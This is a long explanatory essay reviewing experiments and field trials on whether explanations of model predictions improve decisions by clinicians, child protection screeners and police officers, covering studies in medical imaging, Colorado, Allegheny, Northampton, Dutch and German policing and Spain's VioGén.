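Many researchers ask whether explanations make clinicians accept a model's advice, which is easier to measure than whether the decision was right. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment with 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They made a decision on each of a series of short cases before and after seeing a model's advice. The advice was the model's result alone, the result with SHAP factor contributions, or the result with those contributions and a written clinical interpretation.

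Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical interpretation. The average weight of advice rose in each group, though not equally:

| Group | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctors | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

Acceptance rose most among senior doctors, who had been the most sceptical. Among fellows and among surgical department staff, the differences between displays could have been due to chance. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings generally rose with acceptance.

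A designer could fairly conclude that clinicians need a sentence explaining what the bars mean for the patient. But the results don't show that patients would have received a more suitable amount of blood. Giving the model's advice more weight improves a decision only when the model is closer to the right answer than the doctor is. The members of the public who judged moles also followed the model more when its advice came with reasons in words, which led them to make more mistakes when the model was wrong.

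Acceptance in principle may not affect decisions at all. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, Baskerville, Willaime and colleagues (2026) asked ten British radiologists to judge how far lung cancers had spread. Each worked on three cases, first giving their own answer, then seeing a simulated AI recommendation, and finally seeing it explained with a heat map, a plot of similar training cases or a decision tree. They could change their answer after the recommendation and again after the explanation.

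The radiologists said that they would be more willing to adopt a system with any of these explanations than one with none, and that the explanations helped them decide whether to accept a recommendation. But only one of them changed an answer after seeing an explanation, although the researchers had given each radiologist one deliberately wrong recommendation. The radiologists had almost 15 years' experience on average and may already have been right, in which case the explanations only made them more comfortable with recommendations they didn't need.

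### Fifty-one studies of medical images

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies, published up to November 2025, in which health professionals evaluated explanations of models that read medical images. The results look much more favourable than those of the trials above. Of the 34 studies that directly measured decisions, 23 reported a benefit, six had mixed results, four found no change and one found harm.

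These figures don't show what explanations add, because the baseline could be either a model without explanations or no model at all. For example, the review's positive results include an experiment that would belong with those that found no change if the baseline were the model alone. In this experiment, 35 neurosurgeons classified brain tumours from MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without a model, 87.7% with the model's prediction alone, and 88.5% with the prediction and heat maps. The 0.8 points added by the heat maps could be chance, and 31% of the changes that surgeons made because of the explanations were wrong.

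Most of the studies were also small, and 33 of the 51 had ten clinicians or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 as having a high risk of bias and eight as having a low risk. None of these eight, as they describe them, shows that clinicians diagnosed more accurately with an explanation than with a prediction alone. In one, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. Several of the others measured only what people thought of the explanations.

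Only six studies directly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that they did, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the unfavourable studies, ten clinicians followed the model in 86% of cases, although the researchers had deliberately included wrong predictions. Explanations also failed to help in a larger experiment outside the review, where 92 radiologists reading mammograms relied on wrong suggestions just as much with heat maps as without them, whether or not the maps came with numerical details. The review excluded this experiment because people rather than software had made the explanations, but this makes the result stronger evidence, since a better algorithm would not have improved the maps.

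The type of explanation seems to matter. Ud Din and colleagues found more promising results for example-based methods, which show similar cases or counterfactuals, and for concept-based methods, which describe an image in terms doctors use, such as anatomical landmarks. They suggest that clinicians have to think when they compare examples but can look at a heat map passively.

It is plausible that example-based explanations improve medical decisions, but the evidence is thin. In the study described as the strongest for these methods, 118 people who were not medical experts preferred counterfactual images to two kinds of heat map. The reported advantages were in understanding, trust and satisfaction, not in diagnosis. In another study, seeing similar cases raised the accuracy of 16 clinicians from 78.8% to 80.9%. But in a larger experiment by Xu and colleagues, doctors who saw similar images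 gained no more than those who saw only the prediction.

The most useful comparison for concept-based methods comes from two studies of prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps and similar explanations poorly, mainly because the explanations marked the wrong places. In the other, seven radiologists who used an interactive display of medical concepts understood the model better and scored the scans more accurately. These results are encouraging, but they come from very few people, and the studies differed in more than the type of explanation.

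The review and the trials can therefore both be right. Clinicians often do better with a model and its explanations than with no model, and they usually like the explanations. When researchers isolate the effect of the explanations, most find a gain of a few points at best, and they rarely find that explanations keep clinicians from following the model when it is wrong.

### What defenders of explanation reply

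Defenders can say that most of the negative results come from heat maps, which show the parts of an image that a model used but not what it detected there. Jabbour saw the failure in the Michigan trial as a reason to develop better tools, because clinicians have to be able to understand the explanations they are given. Even small changes in design may matter. In a study of 16 clinicians that Ud Din and colleagues cite, heat maps from a lower layer of the network, in traditional colours, led to better accuracy than other versions.

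The best support for this reply is a protocol in which ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. They diagnosed more accurately than with the usual single prediction, and their trust better matched the model's reliability. The protocol is close to what Miller proposed, but ten clinicians are too few to establish that it works. Written reasons give doctors much more information than a heat map does, but they didn't clearly improve decisions in either of the large experiments that used them. Nobody has yet shown in a large trial that a better explanation than a heat map helps doctors catch errors.

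Another reply is that these experiments are artificial. The primary care doctors in the skin study couldn't examine the patient, ask how long the rash had been there or see the patient's age. The sonographers estimated the length of a pregnancy by eye, though in practice they measure the fetus. No patient would suffer from a wrong answer, and nobody used a system for long. A doctor who works with the same display for a year might learn which patterns in it tend to accompany a bad prediction.

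Explanations could also be less useful in ordinary hospital work than in experiments, because doctors with other patients waiting may have little time to study them. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, 45 emergency doctors at an American hospital system received a model's predictions with heat maps while treating patients. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses. In a more recent study at three centres, clinicians graded narrowed neck arteries more accurately with a system that explained its answers in real time. Researchers can credit such an improvement to the explanations only if some clinicians use the same system without them.

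Defenders also object when critics treat unchanged trust or reliance as a failure, because a good explanation should sometimes make a doctor trust a model less. If the ten clinicians who estimated the length of pregnancies had relied on the model more when it was right and less when it was wrong, their average reliance might not have changed. The objection is sound, but it also means that greater acceptance doesn't show that explanations work, whether among the doctors who gave more weight to advice about blood products or the radiologists who would rather adopt an explained system.

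### What nobody has tested in routine care

Only four of the 51 studies in the review took place during real or nearly real patient care. Almost none measured what happened to patients afterwards. None followed clinicians over time, so it is unknown whether doctors learn to use explanations better with practice, stop looking at them after a few weeks, or gradually lose the habit of thinking a case through on their own. The review also covers only images, so it leaves out the bars that accompany many hospital risk scores.

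Part of the problem is that past experiments have been small. If an explanation raised doctors' accuracy from 73% to 75%, the standard formula shows that researchers would need about 7,500 decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if decisions by the same doctor tend to be alike. To detect a change of that size among the model's errors alone, they would need about 37,500 decisions in each group if the model was wrong one time in five. The Michigan trial had fewer than 700 decisions with biased models in each group. It could have detected a large benefit from explanations, which is what regulators were hoping for, but it would probably have missed a small one.

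A hospital that already shows its staff a model's predictions could collect enough decisions to test whether explanations help. It would randomly choose some staff to see explanations with the predictions and others to see only the predictions. It would have to run the comparison for months, record what staff decided when the model was wrong, and check what happened to the patients.

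## What happened when child protection workers were given scores

From November 2020 to March 2022, child protection teams in a large Colorado county decided which reports of abuse to investigate, and chance determined whether they could see a risk score for the family. In *Better Together?*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills followed the 4,681 children involved through the state's hospital records. Children did somewhat better when the teams had the score. The original plan also included a display of the reasons behind the score, which could have shown whether explaining it helps, but the agency asked to leave it out.

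### The Colorado trial

Like the score shown in Sibyl, this score forecast, on a scale from 1 to 20, how likely a child was to be removed from home within two years. Most of its predictive power came from the family's past contact with child protection, and it used nothing from the current report. In a pair of children where only one was later removed, that child had the higher score about 76% of the time.

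Each team had about five workers. They read the caller's account aloud and looked up the family's history, and one of them, usually the supervisor, opened the scoring tool. For about half of the households, the screen showed each child's score, with the highest most prominent, and the matching probability of removal in a corner (14% for a score of 15, 48% for a 20). For the rest, it showed no score. A family that was reported again stayed in the same group. Teams could ignore the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

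The workers knew what the score predicted and what kind of information went into it. Their training had included cases where the score was a poor guide, such as a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. Nobody told them why a particular score was high or low.

Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial:

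| Hospital visits | Per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | Chance of a difference this large if the score did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54 | −13% | 11% |
| Injury | 17 | −21% | 7% |
| Preventable with better care | 14 | −12% | 34% |
| Substance use or exposure | 8 | −44% | 6% |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 14% |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −16% | 59% |

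Each of these results is uncertain on its own. The effect on injuries, for example, could plausibly be anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise. The researchers also put the six measures on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than other children, so the fall was about a ninth of that gap.

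The researchers had specified the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. Other combinations gave similar results, the weakest with a p-value of 0.10. All six measures fell, but this is weaker evidence than six independent declines would be because the measures overlap. A broken arm, for example, can count as both an emergency and an injury. New reports about the same children and removals from home did not change detectably, though the trial was too small to show much about removals.

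### How a score can help when teams don't follow it

Seeing the scores changed which children the teams chose to investigate. Teams investigated about 30% of cases with or without the tool, and high-scoring children were no more likely to be investigated when the team could see their scores. Investigators, who didn't see the scores, found injuries on about 11% of the children sent to them by teams with the score and 6% of those sent by teams without it. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterwards if the team had seen the score, though that difference was only marginally significant.

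Grimon and Mills think the score summed up the family's history, which left the team free to concentrate on what the score couldn't include. Suppose two families score 19. In one, the violence was ten years ago and the man responsible has gone, while in the other he moved back last week. A team that can see both scores already knows that both histories are bad, and can spend its few minutes on what has changed.

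The notes that teams typed during their meetings give this some support. When the score was available, notes mentioned siblings or custody 4.1 percentage points more often, and words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", 4.3 points more often. The benefit to children also came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

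These changes in wording are small, however, and the words about time included "past" and "history", so some of the increase could be extra talk about the record that the score summarised. Any number on the screen might also have reminded people to think about the family's past. For 11% of the children in the score group, the team tried to open the score and found it temporarily unavailable, and these children did about as well as those in the comparison group. This suggests that seeing a number mattered, but leaves open whether the number had to be accurate.

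### The explanations that the trial left out

The trial's plan, registered with the American Economic Association (AEA RCT Registry, 2020), had four groups of families. Teams would see nothing for one group, only a score for another, only an explanation for the third, and both for the last. The version with both was meant to be the main one. It would have shown the score with factor contributions and a "sandbox" for trying out other values, much like the bars and the what-if view in Sibyl. In September 2022 the researchers added a note saying that the agency had asked them, for reasons of feasibility, to compare only two groups, one with a score and one without.

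The trial therefore shows that workers can make better decisions with a score even when nobody explains it case by case. It is unknown whether explanations would have increased or reduced the benefit, and the proposed mechanism makes either plausible. Bars for this model would mostly have shown earlier referrals and investigations. They might have saved the team some searching, or revealed that a score of 18 was due to a father who no longer sees the child. But they might also have drawn the discussion back to the family's history and away from the new facts that seem to have produced the benefit.

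These workers understood from their training what the score predicted and what information it used, and they had seen examples of where it would mislead them, so the result doesn't support giving workers unexplained scores either. Since every team had this training, the trial can't show how much it contributed.

The researchers expected the extra groups to be too small to give clear answers, and they were probably right. If an explanation increased the benefit by half, or another 0.025 standard deviations, a comparison would need about 37,000 children to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, judging by the trial's precision. At the trial's pace, that would take the county 11 years. Counties in Pennsylvania and California have similar tools, so several agencies could run the comparison together much faster.

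### The Northampton trial

Another randomised trial, in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, covered 4,752 referrals over 14 months. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports that supervisors who received a risk score alongside the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them. Little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

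*New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports*, an article from LehighValleyNews.com, describes the screen that county officials showed to council members. It was a dial from 1 to 20, like a speedometer, with five coloured sections from light blue for very low risk to bright red for very high. The article mentions no list of reasons for the score. The demonstration took place during a trial run, so the screen in the randomised trial may have been different. But that trial tested the effect of having the score, so, like the Colorado trial, it leaves the value of an explanation uncertain.

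Both trials suggest that a score can help, but the Northampton supervisors acted on high scores and the Colorado teams apparently didn't. Later reports are also a weaker measure of harm than hospital visits, because they may fall when children are safer or when a child in foster care has left the home that people were reporting. In Colorado, hospital visits fell but later reports didn't detectably fall, and Grimon and Mills regard such reports as a noisy measure.

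Baron and colleagues found no sign that the score widened racial gaps, although a score trained on past decisions might be expected to repeat the prejudices in them. In Colorado, Black children with low scores seemed to face far fewer investigations when teams had the score, but the trial included only about 170 Black children. The evidence from Allegheny County is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change in disparities after the county introduced the tool, but Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, found that it narrowed the gaps between Black and White children in investigations and removals. In both Colorado and Allegheny, researchers calculated that following the score automatically would have produced larger disparities than workers did when they used it with discretion.

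### What Allegheny workers guessed about their tool

Allegheny County publishes a lot about its screening tool, but it told its own staff very little because the designers and managers worried that workers who understood the model would adjust what they typed in to get the score they wanted. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours over two visits watching and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The tool gave them only a number or a message saying whether an investigation was required.

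The workers made up for this by guessing. After researching a family, screeners would "gamble on what this score's gonna be" before running the tool. Without meaning to, they had invented their own version of forward simulation. Their guesses were often good, and so were many of their beliefs about the model, though not all:

| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More earlier referrals mean a higher score | Correct |
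| Younger children get higher scores | Largely correct |
| More people on the report mean a higher score | True of parents, victims and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered the score |
| Receiving public assistance raises the score | The model stopped using those records in 2018 |
| The current allegation makes little difference | The model has counted the broad type of allegation since 2018 |

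One screener, who compared using the tool to "religious faith", told the researchers that allegations did not affect the score, then reran a case with new allegations and saw the score rise. A supervisor had run one case several times and seen the score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information.

Mistakes like these matter because workers used their beliefs about the model to judge whether a score was too high. A worker who thinks a family's benefit claims raised the score will discount it, even though the claims had no effect. Keeping the model secret also didn't entirely stop workers from gaming it. One worker, who believed correctly that the type of allegation affected the score, was careful not to enter too many allegations, to avoid raising the score unfairly.

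The workers also had information that the model lacked. In one case they attributed a high score to the father's records and overrode it because he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another they investigated despite a low score because the caller's account of a visiting relative worried them. They discounted repeated reports that separated parents made against each other, and a criminal record followed by ten clean years.

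The Allegheny workers picked out a reason for the score, compared it with what they knew and adjusted. Supporters of factor lists hope for this behaviour, which Zytek and colleagues looked for but did not find when they tested Sibyl. But the Allegheny workers had to guess the reason. If the father's records had barely affected the score, they were correcting for an error that wasn't there. A list of contributions could have shown them how much the records mattered, provided they read it correctly.

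Many of their requests were for that kind of information. One screener wanted "the top three things influencing the score". Others wanted to know which members of the family had contributed and by how much, and one wondered whether dead relatives counted. Several wanted to remove a person or a factor and see what the score would be. Scores from about 10 to 14 frustrated them most, and they generally disregarded these because they could learn so little from a middling number. Some also wanted help justifying a decision to the caseworker, who would have to visit the family and never saw the score.

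Several workers said the score helped most when they were undecided, which fits the Colorado finding that the benefit came from complicated cases. This poses a problem for designers, because a middling score is least informative for undecided workers, who most want help. An explanation could be more useful beside a middling score than beside a very low or high one, such as 2 or 19, but nobody has tested this.

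### When the score was wrong

The software fault in Allegheny made it possible to test these habits, because the tool showed some workers wrong scores without anyone knowing. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. The errors were usually small, but in some cases the fault added or removed a flag that required an investigation unless a supervisor approved an exception.

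Workers appropriately overrode the tool in most of the cases where its recommendation was wrong. They were slightly too willing to follow a flag that should not have been there, but they didn't miss cases because the score was too low. If two reports should both have scored 12 but one was shown as an 8, the odds that workers would investigate were about 1.7 times as high for the one shown as an 8.

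A low score is very unlikely to have made workers keener to investigate, so the affected cases must have differed in other ways. The fault fed zeros to the model, which could lower the scores of families with long histories, but workers could still read those histories in the original records. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the errors were not random and that the comparison may partly reflect differences between the cases. The result is still evidence against the fear that workers would follow any score they were shown. They had no explanation of the score to check, but they could use what the caller told them, the records and their own judgement.

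Overriding a faulty score protects one family but doesn't fix the fault, which can affect the next. The tool had a box for written feedback, but workers told Kawakami and colleagues that they didn't always get a reply, and that the replies they got usually explained why the score was right. Some had stopped using the box. A supervisor who saw a 14 become a 7 couldn't tell whether a query had broken or the model was responding to something real, and had little reason to expect an answer.

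### Minutes, colleagues and rules

Workers have very little time to consider any explanation of a score. In the Colorado trial, only about a quarter of the discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes a large county in the western United States where a team meets for an hour to decide on up to four reports. Team members do this only a few times a month, so they have little chance to learn a display's quirks.

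That study also tries to measure the effect of a score by comparing morning sessions, which could display it, with afternoon sessions, which couldn't. But the researchers had no reliable record of which sessions were in the morning and which were in the afternoon before the score was introduced, so they can't show that the two groups had been alike. They also give conflicting accounts of whether teams with the score investigated more low-risk reports or fewer. Their figures are much weaker evidence than the results of the two randomised trials.

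A group needs different things from a display than one person does. In the Colorado trial, one person looked at the screen and read the scores out. A number is easy to read out, but with ten bars of different lengths, the person reading them out would have to choose which to mention and put them into words. But a group can catch a misreading that one person would act on. Grimon and Mills suspect that discussion helped teams use the score well, but the trial had no lone workers for comparison, and larger teams did not clearly protect children better than smaller ones.

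Rules can override a worker's own understanding. In Allegheny, a flag appears when the score for removal reaches 18. After the tool was introduced, the share of cases investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that warranted the flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that, after accounting for the type of allegation and the worker handling the call, most of the change was due to the flag, and how high the score was made little further difference.

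Analysts held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the flag, and staff had to give a written reason for each override. "Someone's watching," said one supervisor, and some workers admitted to following the tool against their own judgement. While the researchers watched, a screener who said the score had never changed a recommendation changed one because the score was high, though not high enough for a flag. Supervisors also felt pressure to override the flag from caseworkers who had too many families to visit. How often people follow the model here is therefore a poor measure of whether they trust or understand it.

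In the Northampton demonstration, supervisors had to approve every decision not to investigate, and they ran each of those reports through the tool. If the score was between 1 and 8, they didn't have to read the file. This saves time, but the Colorado teams seem to have benefited from combining the score with the caller's account, which a supervisor can't do without opening the file. Explaining the score wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in it.

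The other difficulty is that the tools predict something different from what workers have to judge. Allegheny's first model also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county later dropped that prediction because a high score could reflect factors other than serious abuse, as its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Removal from home is closer to what workers care about, but the prediction covers the next two years, and the outcome depends partly on their own agency's decisions. One screener pointed out that investigating a family is bound to raise the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children".

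Some Allegheny workers rejected the forecast for this reason. Others thought a longer view could be useful, but nobody had shown them how to combine it with a decision about a child's safety this week. The Colorado teams' score had the same two-year target. At the end of the trial, their supervisors could still correctly explain that it summarized a family's history and didn't cover every kind of future risk.

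## What is known about explanations for police officers

Research on explanations for police officers consists of a few small studies, most of them Dutch or German, whereas one recent review found 51 studies on medical images alone. One reason is that researchers have trouble getting access to officers and to the models police use. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025) found serving Dutch officers hesitant to take part because of discussions about the European Union's new AI law, so they recruited 12 retired officers for *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*. In Germany, Beer, Mindlin and colleagues (2025) met regularly with a police research unit for six months to prepare *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, but compliance rules still kept them from using the model they wanted to explain.

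It is also hard to tell whether a police decision was a good one. A laboratory can confirm that a mole was a melanoma. But if police patrol a street because a model forecast a burglary there, and no burglary follows, the forecast may have been wrong or the patrol may have deterred the burglar.

Recorded crime depends partly on where police patrol. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences a year. Police detect 10% of them in the first and 20% in the second, which they patrol twice as much, so they record 10 offences in the first and 20 in the second. A model trained on those records rates the second neighbourhood as twice as risky, so police send more patrols there and detect more offences. A researcher who used the same records to judge officers' decisions would partly be measuring where police had patrolled.

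### Agreement and explanation in two Dutch experiments

The best experiment avoids this problem by measuring trust instead of outcomes. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three invented emergencies: a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to help seal off the area, and a simulated AI system recommended one of two places to go. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place most would favour. For example, officers would want to be near the motorway after a cash machine robbery, because the robbers usually escape that way. The researchers randomised whether the system recommended the favoured place or the other one, and whether it gave a one-sentence reason.

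The officers then rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7:

| Recommended place | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The one officers would favour | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| The other one | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers' trust rose by about 0.4 points when a recommendation agreed with their usual judgement. Explanations raised trust by about 0.1 points, which could easily be chance, since the effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.4. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds that officers would follow the recommendation by about 1.3. Child protection screeners in Colorado also said their main reason for trusting a score was that it agreed with their intuition.

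Selten and colleagues overstate their results when they write that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Officers rated even the unexplained recommendations that went against their judgement above the middle of the scale. The explanations were also very short, and the one about motorways repeated something officers already believed. None of the scenarios had a right answer, so the experiment can't show whether officers who rejected a recommendation were correcting the system or being stubborn. If the pattern holds in real work, officers will catch a model's mistakes that conflict with their experience but miss those that match their prejudices.

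Mehrotra and colleagues tested retired police officers on a task with defined right answers. In each of eight rounds, the officers chose where to send a patrol, using investigation notes and a simulated AI assistant. Some saw no explanation, and others saw one in words, in pictures or in both. Those who saw both did not make better choices. They reported more trust, 61 against 41 on a scale from −100 to 100, but this is weak evidence because only 12 officers were split among the four displays. On average, the officers were right in four rounds. The assistant was also right in four, and the notes pointed to the right place in five.

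The researchers decided in advance which places were correct, because identifying them in real life would require complete information about every area. They repeated the experiment with 180 members of the public, who found visual explanations more useful than no explanation but did not rely on the assistant more appropriately when they had them. Twelve participants said they simply accepted the assistant's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

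Citizens may react to explanations differently from police officers. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, found that any form of explanation made citizens trust a recommendation more. They suggest that people may be responding to the effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains. If so, a police force could win public trust as easily with a poor explanation as with a good one.

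### The Dutch crime map and the people who interpreted it

*In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2021) reports a 31-month study of the Dutch police's Crime Anticipation System in ordinary use. The system divides the country into small squares and colours those where a crime such as burglary is most likely, with darker colours for higher probabilities. The map does not show the reasons for its predictions. Police managers, who were supposed to plan patrols with it, hardly looked at it and left it to intelligence officers, office staff who had previously searched databases on request.

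At first, these staff copied the forecasts into a weekly list, which meant choosing a time slot from a menu 168 times. The managers found the list too long and too vague to use. The intelligence officers then asked the system's developers which factors explained each coloured square. One said that even the top three would help, and a screener in Allegheny County had asked for almost the same thing.

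They wanted to know why a square was red so that they could decide what to recommend. If the reason was past burglaries, they could recommend more patrols, but if it was that wealthy people lived there, it made more sense to warn residents about their locks. The developers gave them a list of all the factors and said the algorithm could not easily display why it had predicted something. This is surprising because the researchers describe the model as a logistic regression with 47 factors. Such a model converts a weighted sum into a probability, so software could have calculated each factor's contribution about as easily as in Colorado.

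The intelligence officers searched police records for the reasons behind the system's predictions. They discovered, for instance, why it predicted so many burglaries in the morning. When a family had been out from eight to six, the system apparently counted the burglary as happening at eight. Explanations are supposed to expose this kind of fault, but the staff found it without one. When they suggested another way of calculating the times, the developers insisted that theirs was the only scientifically proven method.

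Eventually the intelligence officers stopped using the forecasts and based their recommendations on figures from a tool they could understand. They said managers nearly always followed these recommendations. One manager still credited the forecasting system with giving direction to police work.

When a Sepsis Watch nurse at Duke phones a doctor, the doctor knows that the alert came from the model and the reasons from the nurse, and can examine the patient. A Dutch police manager could not check a recommendation in a comparable way, or tell how much of it came from the model. An agency that gives a tool to intermediaries therefore still has to explain it to them, or they will find reasons elsewhere. Those reasons may be better than the model's, but nobody compared the burglaries that followed, so it is unknown whether the staff improved the forecasts or only made them more convincing.

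Beer and colleagues tested an explanation tool with four analysts at local police agencies in North Rhine-Westphalia, who receive weekly burglary forecasts and decide which to pass on. The tool had a map and questions they could click on, such as which factors mattered most. The analysts liked getting information they had never had before, and two thought the tool would help newcomers. But the factors were statistics, such as the number of offences within a certain distance and period, and the analysts called them too scientific. One wanted to read that a neighbourhood was low-risk because the people there couldn't afford expensive watches.

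The analysts generally thought the tool's explanations were accurate. But the researchers could not use the real model, so the tool explained a stand-in they had trained to imitate it. In some regions the stand-in found only a quarter of the risk areas, and in others it found half, but almost four in five of its warnings were false. The analysts could not tell this from the explanations.

### A display for the supervisors of police officers

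Some American police departments use models to predict which of their own officers are likely to have an "adverse incident", such as an unjustified use of force. A supervisor sees which officers are flagged and can offer them training or counselling. *Visualizing Meta-Explanations in Early Intervention Systems for Police Departments* (Crockett, Walsh and colleagues, 2017) presents a prototype display for these systems. It argues that supervisors most need to know why a factor is important, which a list of important factors leaves out. The display is meant to add this meta-explanation so that supervisors can act on it.

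Officers in Charlotte, North Carolina, suggested counting calls to suicides, and these calls proved to be among the best predictors of an incident. A bar on a chart could show a supervisor that such calls had raised an officer's predicted risk, but not whether the calls had distressed him or whether officers who attend many of them also work the hardest shifts. Counselling might help in the first case and a new rota in the second. A display could compare officers on the same shift who had attended different numbers of these calls, but this would not prove a cause.

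*Human Lessons Learned Implementing Early Intervention Systems in Charlotte and Nashville* (Naveed, Ackermann and colleagues, 2018) describes changes that members of the same team made when putting a system into use in the two cities. They replaced risk scores with ranks, because supervisors could mistake a score for a probability. Ranks can also mislead, because somebody is always at the top of the list, even in a department where nobody is dangerous. One early chart fitted its vertical axis to each officer's own history. For an officer who was always in the top ten, the axis ran from 1 to 10, and a move from third to sixth looked alarming. The team members recommend an axis that covers at least 1 to 100.

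Supervisors can also dispute the factors shown and write down what the model has missed. If a supervisor decides not to act on a flag and no incident follows, the system gives that supervisor's judgement more weight in future. Critics of static explanations have called for similar systems that users can contest. But Naveed and colleagues were still planning to test which way of identifying an officer's risk factors worked best, so the value of showing these factors to supervisors was unproven.

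### VioGén

A Spanish officer who uses VioGén knows much of what goes into the risk grade because she fills in the form. A 2020 police guide, *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo*, lists indicators such as a criminal record, breaches of court orders, and violence against earlier partners. She would learn little from a list of the factors she entered unless it also showed how much each one counted.

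Officers can also easily misread what the grade predicts. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues explain in a poster on the version used until 2024 that the grade estimated the risk of any new violence, however serious, including psychological abuse and breaches of court orders. A medium grade therefore did not mean a medium risk of murder. In 2019 the ministry added a separate algorithm for very serious or lethal violence, which used only some of the factors.

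Officers using that version could raise the grade but not lower it. If that rule already applied when the 2014 study found that officers accepted 95% of grades, officers had to accept any grade they thought was too high, so their acceptance doesn't show whether they trusted it. Even so, *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that *New York Times* journalists found heavy reliance on the system in 2023.

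The Spanish government introduced a revised version, VioGén-2, in October 2024, and police had to follow a new protocol from July 2025, according to the Ministry of Territorial Policy's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025). StopVAW's *Spain* (2025) reports that the revision abolished the "no risk" grade and requires more detailed information from police. That information may improve the grades, but it doesn't help an officer judge when a grade is wrong.

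The audit evidence is limited too. Eticas's *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022) examined the system from outside, including how women gain access to it, the police interview and form, and how people perceive the algorithm. An audit like this can reveal that a frightened woman misunderstood a question, but it can't show whether the risk grades were right, because that requires outcome data the interior ministry has rarely shared.

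### When a reason becomes a ground for suspicion

A doctor who misreads a factor as a cause may choose the wrong treatment, and a police officer who makes a similar mistake may stop or search an innocent person. Nineteen of the 47 factors in the Dutch forecasting system describe an area's population and housing, such as the number of men, their neighbours' average age and the number of one-parent households. Suppose a square is red partly because many young men live there, and five of the 1,000 young men in the neighbourhood commit burglaries. A long bar for "young male residents" could describe the model accurately, but an officer who stopped one of those men because of it would have the wrong person 199 times out of 200.

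The Dutch developers had left out data about individuals to prevent profiling. But managers told the intelligence officers that forecasts would make more sense if they "dared to add suspects", and the officers began looking for suspects to include. One described checking whether the same suspect was active in an area that the system kept flagging, in order to add that person's name and picture to the forecast. The forecast concerned a place and added no evidence against the suspect beyond what was already in police records, though he may well have been a burglar. An officer who received the forecast and the suspect's details together could easily think that the system had identified him.

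A model that scores people could make this worse. For example, a model might count how often police have stopped a man, and a screen might give "six earlier stops" as the main reason for his high score. If an officer acts on this by stopping him again and finds nothing, the next officer will still see seven earlier stops.

Explanations that use images carry a similar risk. *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement*, by Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues at Europol's Innovation Lab (2025), shows a heat map for a photograph in which software mistook a banana for a handgun. Developers can use such a map to work out what went wrong, but an officer in a hurry might take the coloured patch as confirmation that somebody is armed. The researchers warn that impressive visual explanations may tempt people to accept an output unchallenged, and that different methods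 can highlight quite different parts of the same picture.

They still think that police take a greater risk by leaving explanations out than by including them. For instance, a detector of faked images might have learned to recognise fakes by their size and format, and without an explanation nobody might notice. This is a good reason to give explanations to the people who test a model, but a weaker reason to give them to an officer on patrol, who can't retrain the model and may be dealing with someone face to face. Neither Dutch experiment measured whether officers who saw a reason treated the people it described any differently, so we don't know how large the danger is.

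Martinez and colleagues argue that the same VioGén result can support more police protection for a woman but not the detention of a man before trial. If 20 of every 100 men with a certain grade would attack again, protecting all 100 women would mean 80 unnecessary sets of police visits, which a government might accept. Detaining all 100 men would imprison 80 who would not have attacked again. A list of factors shown beside the grade would be the same for both decisions.

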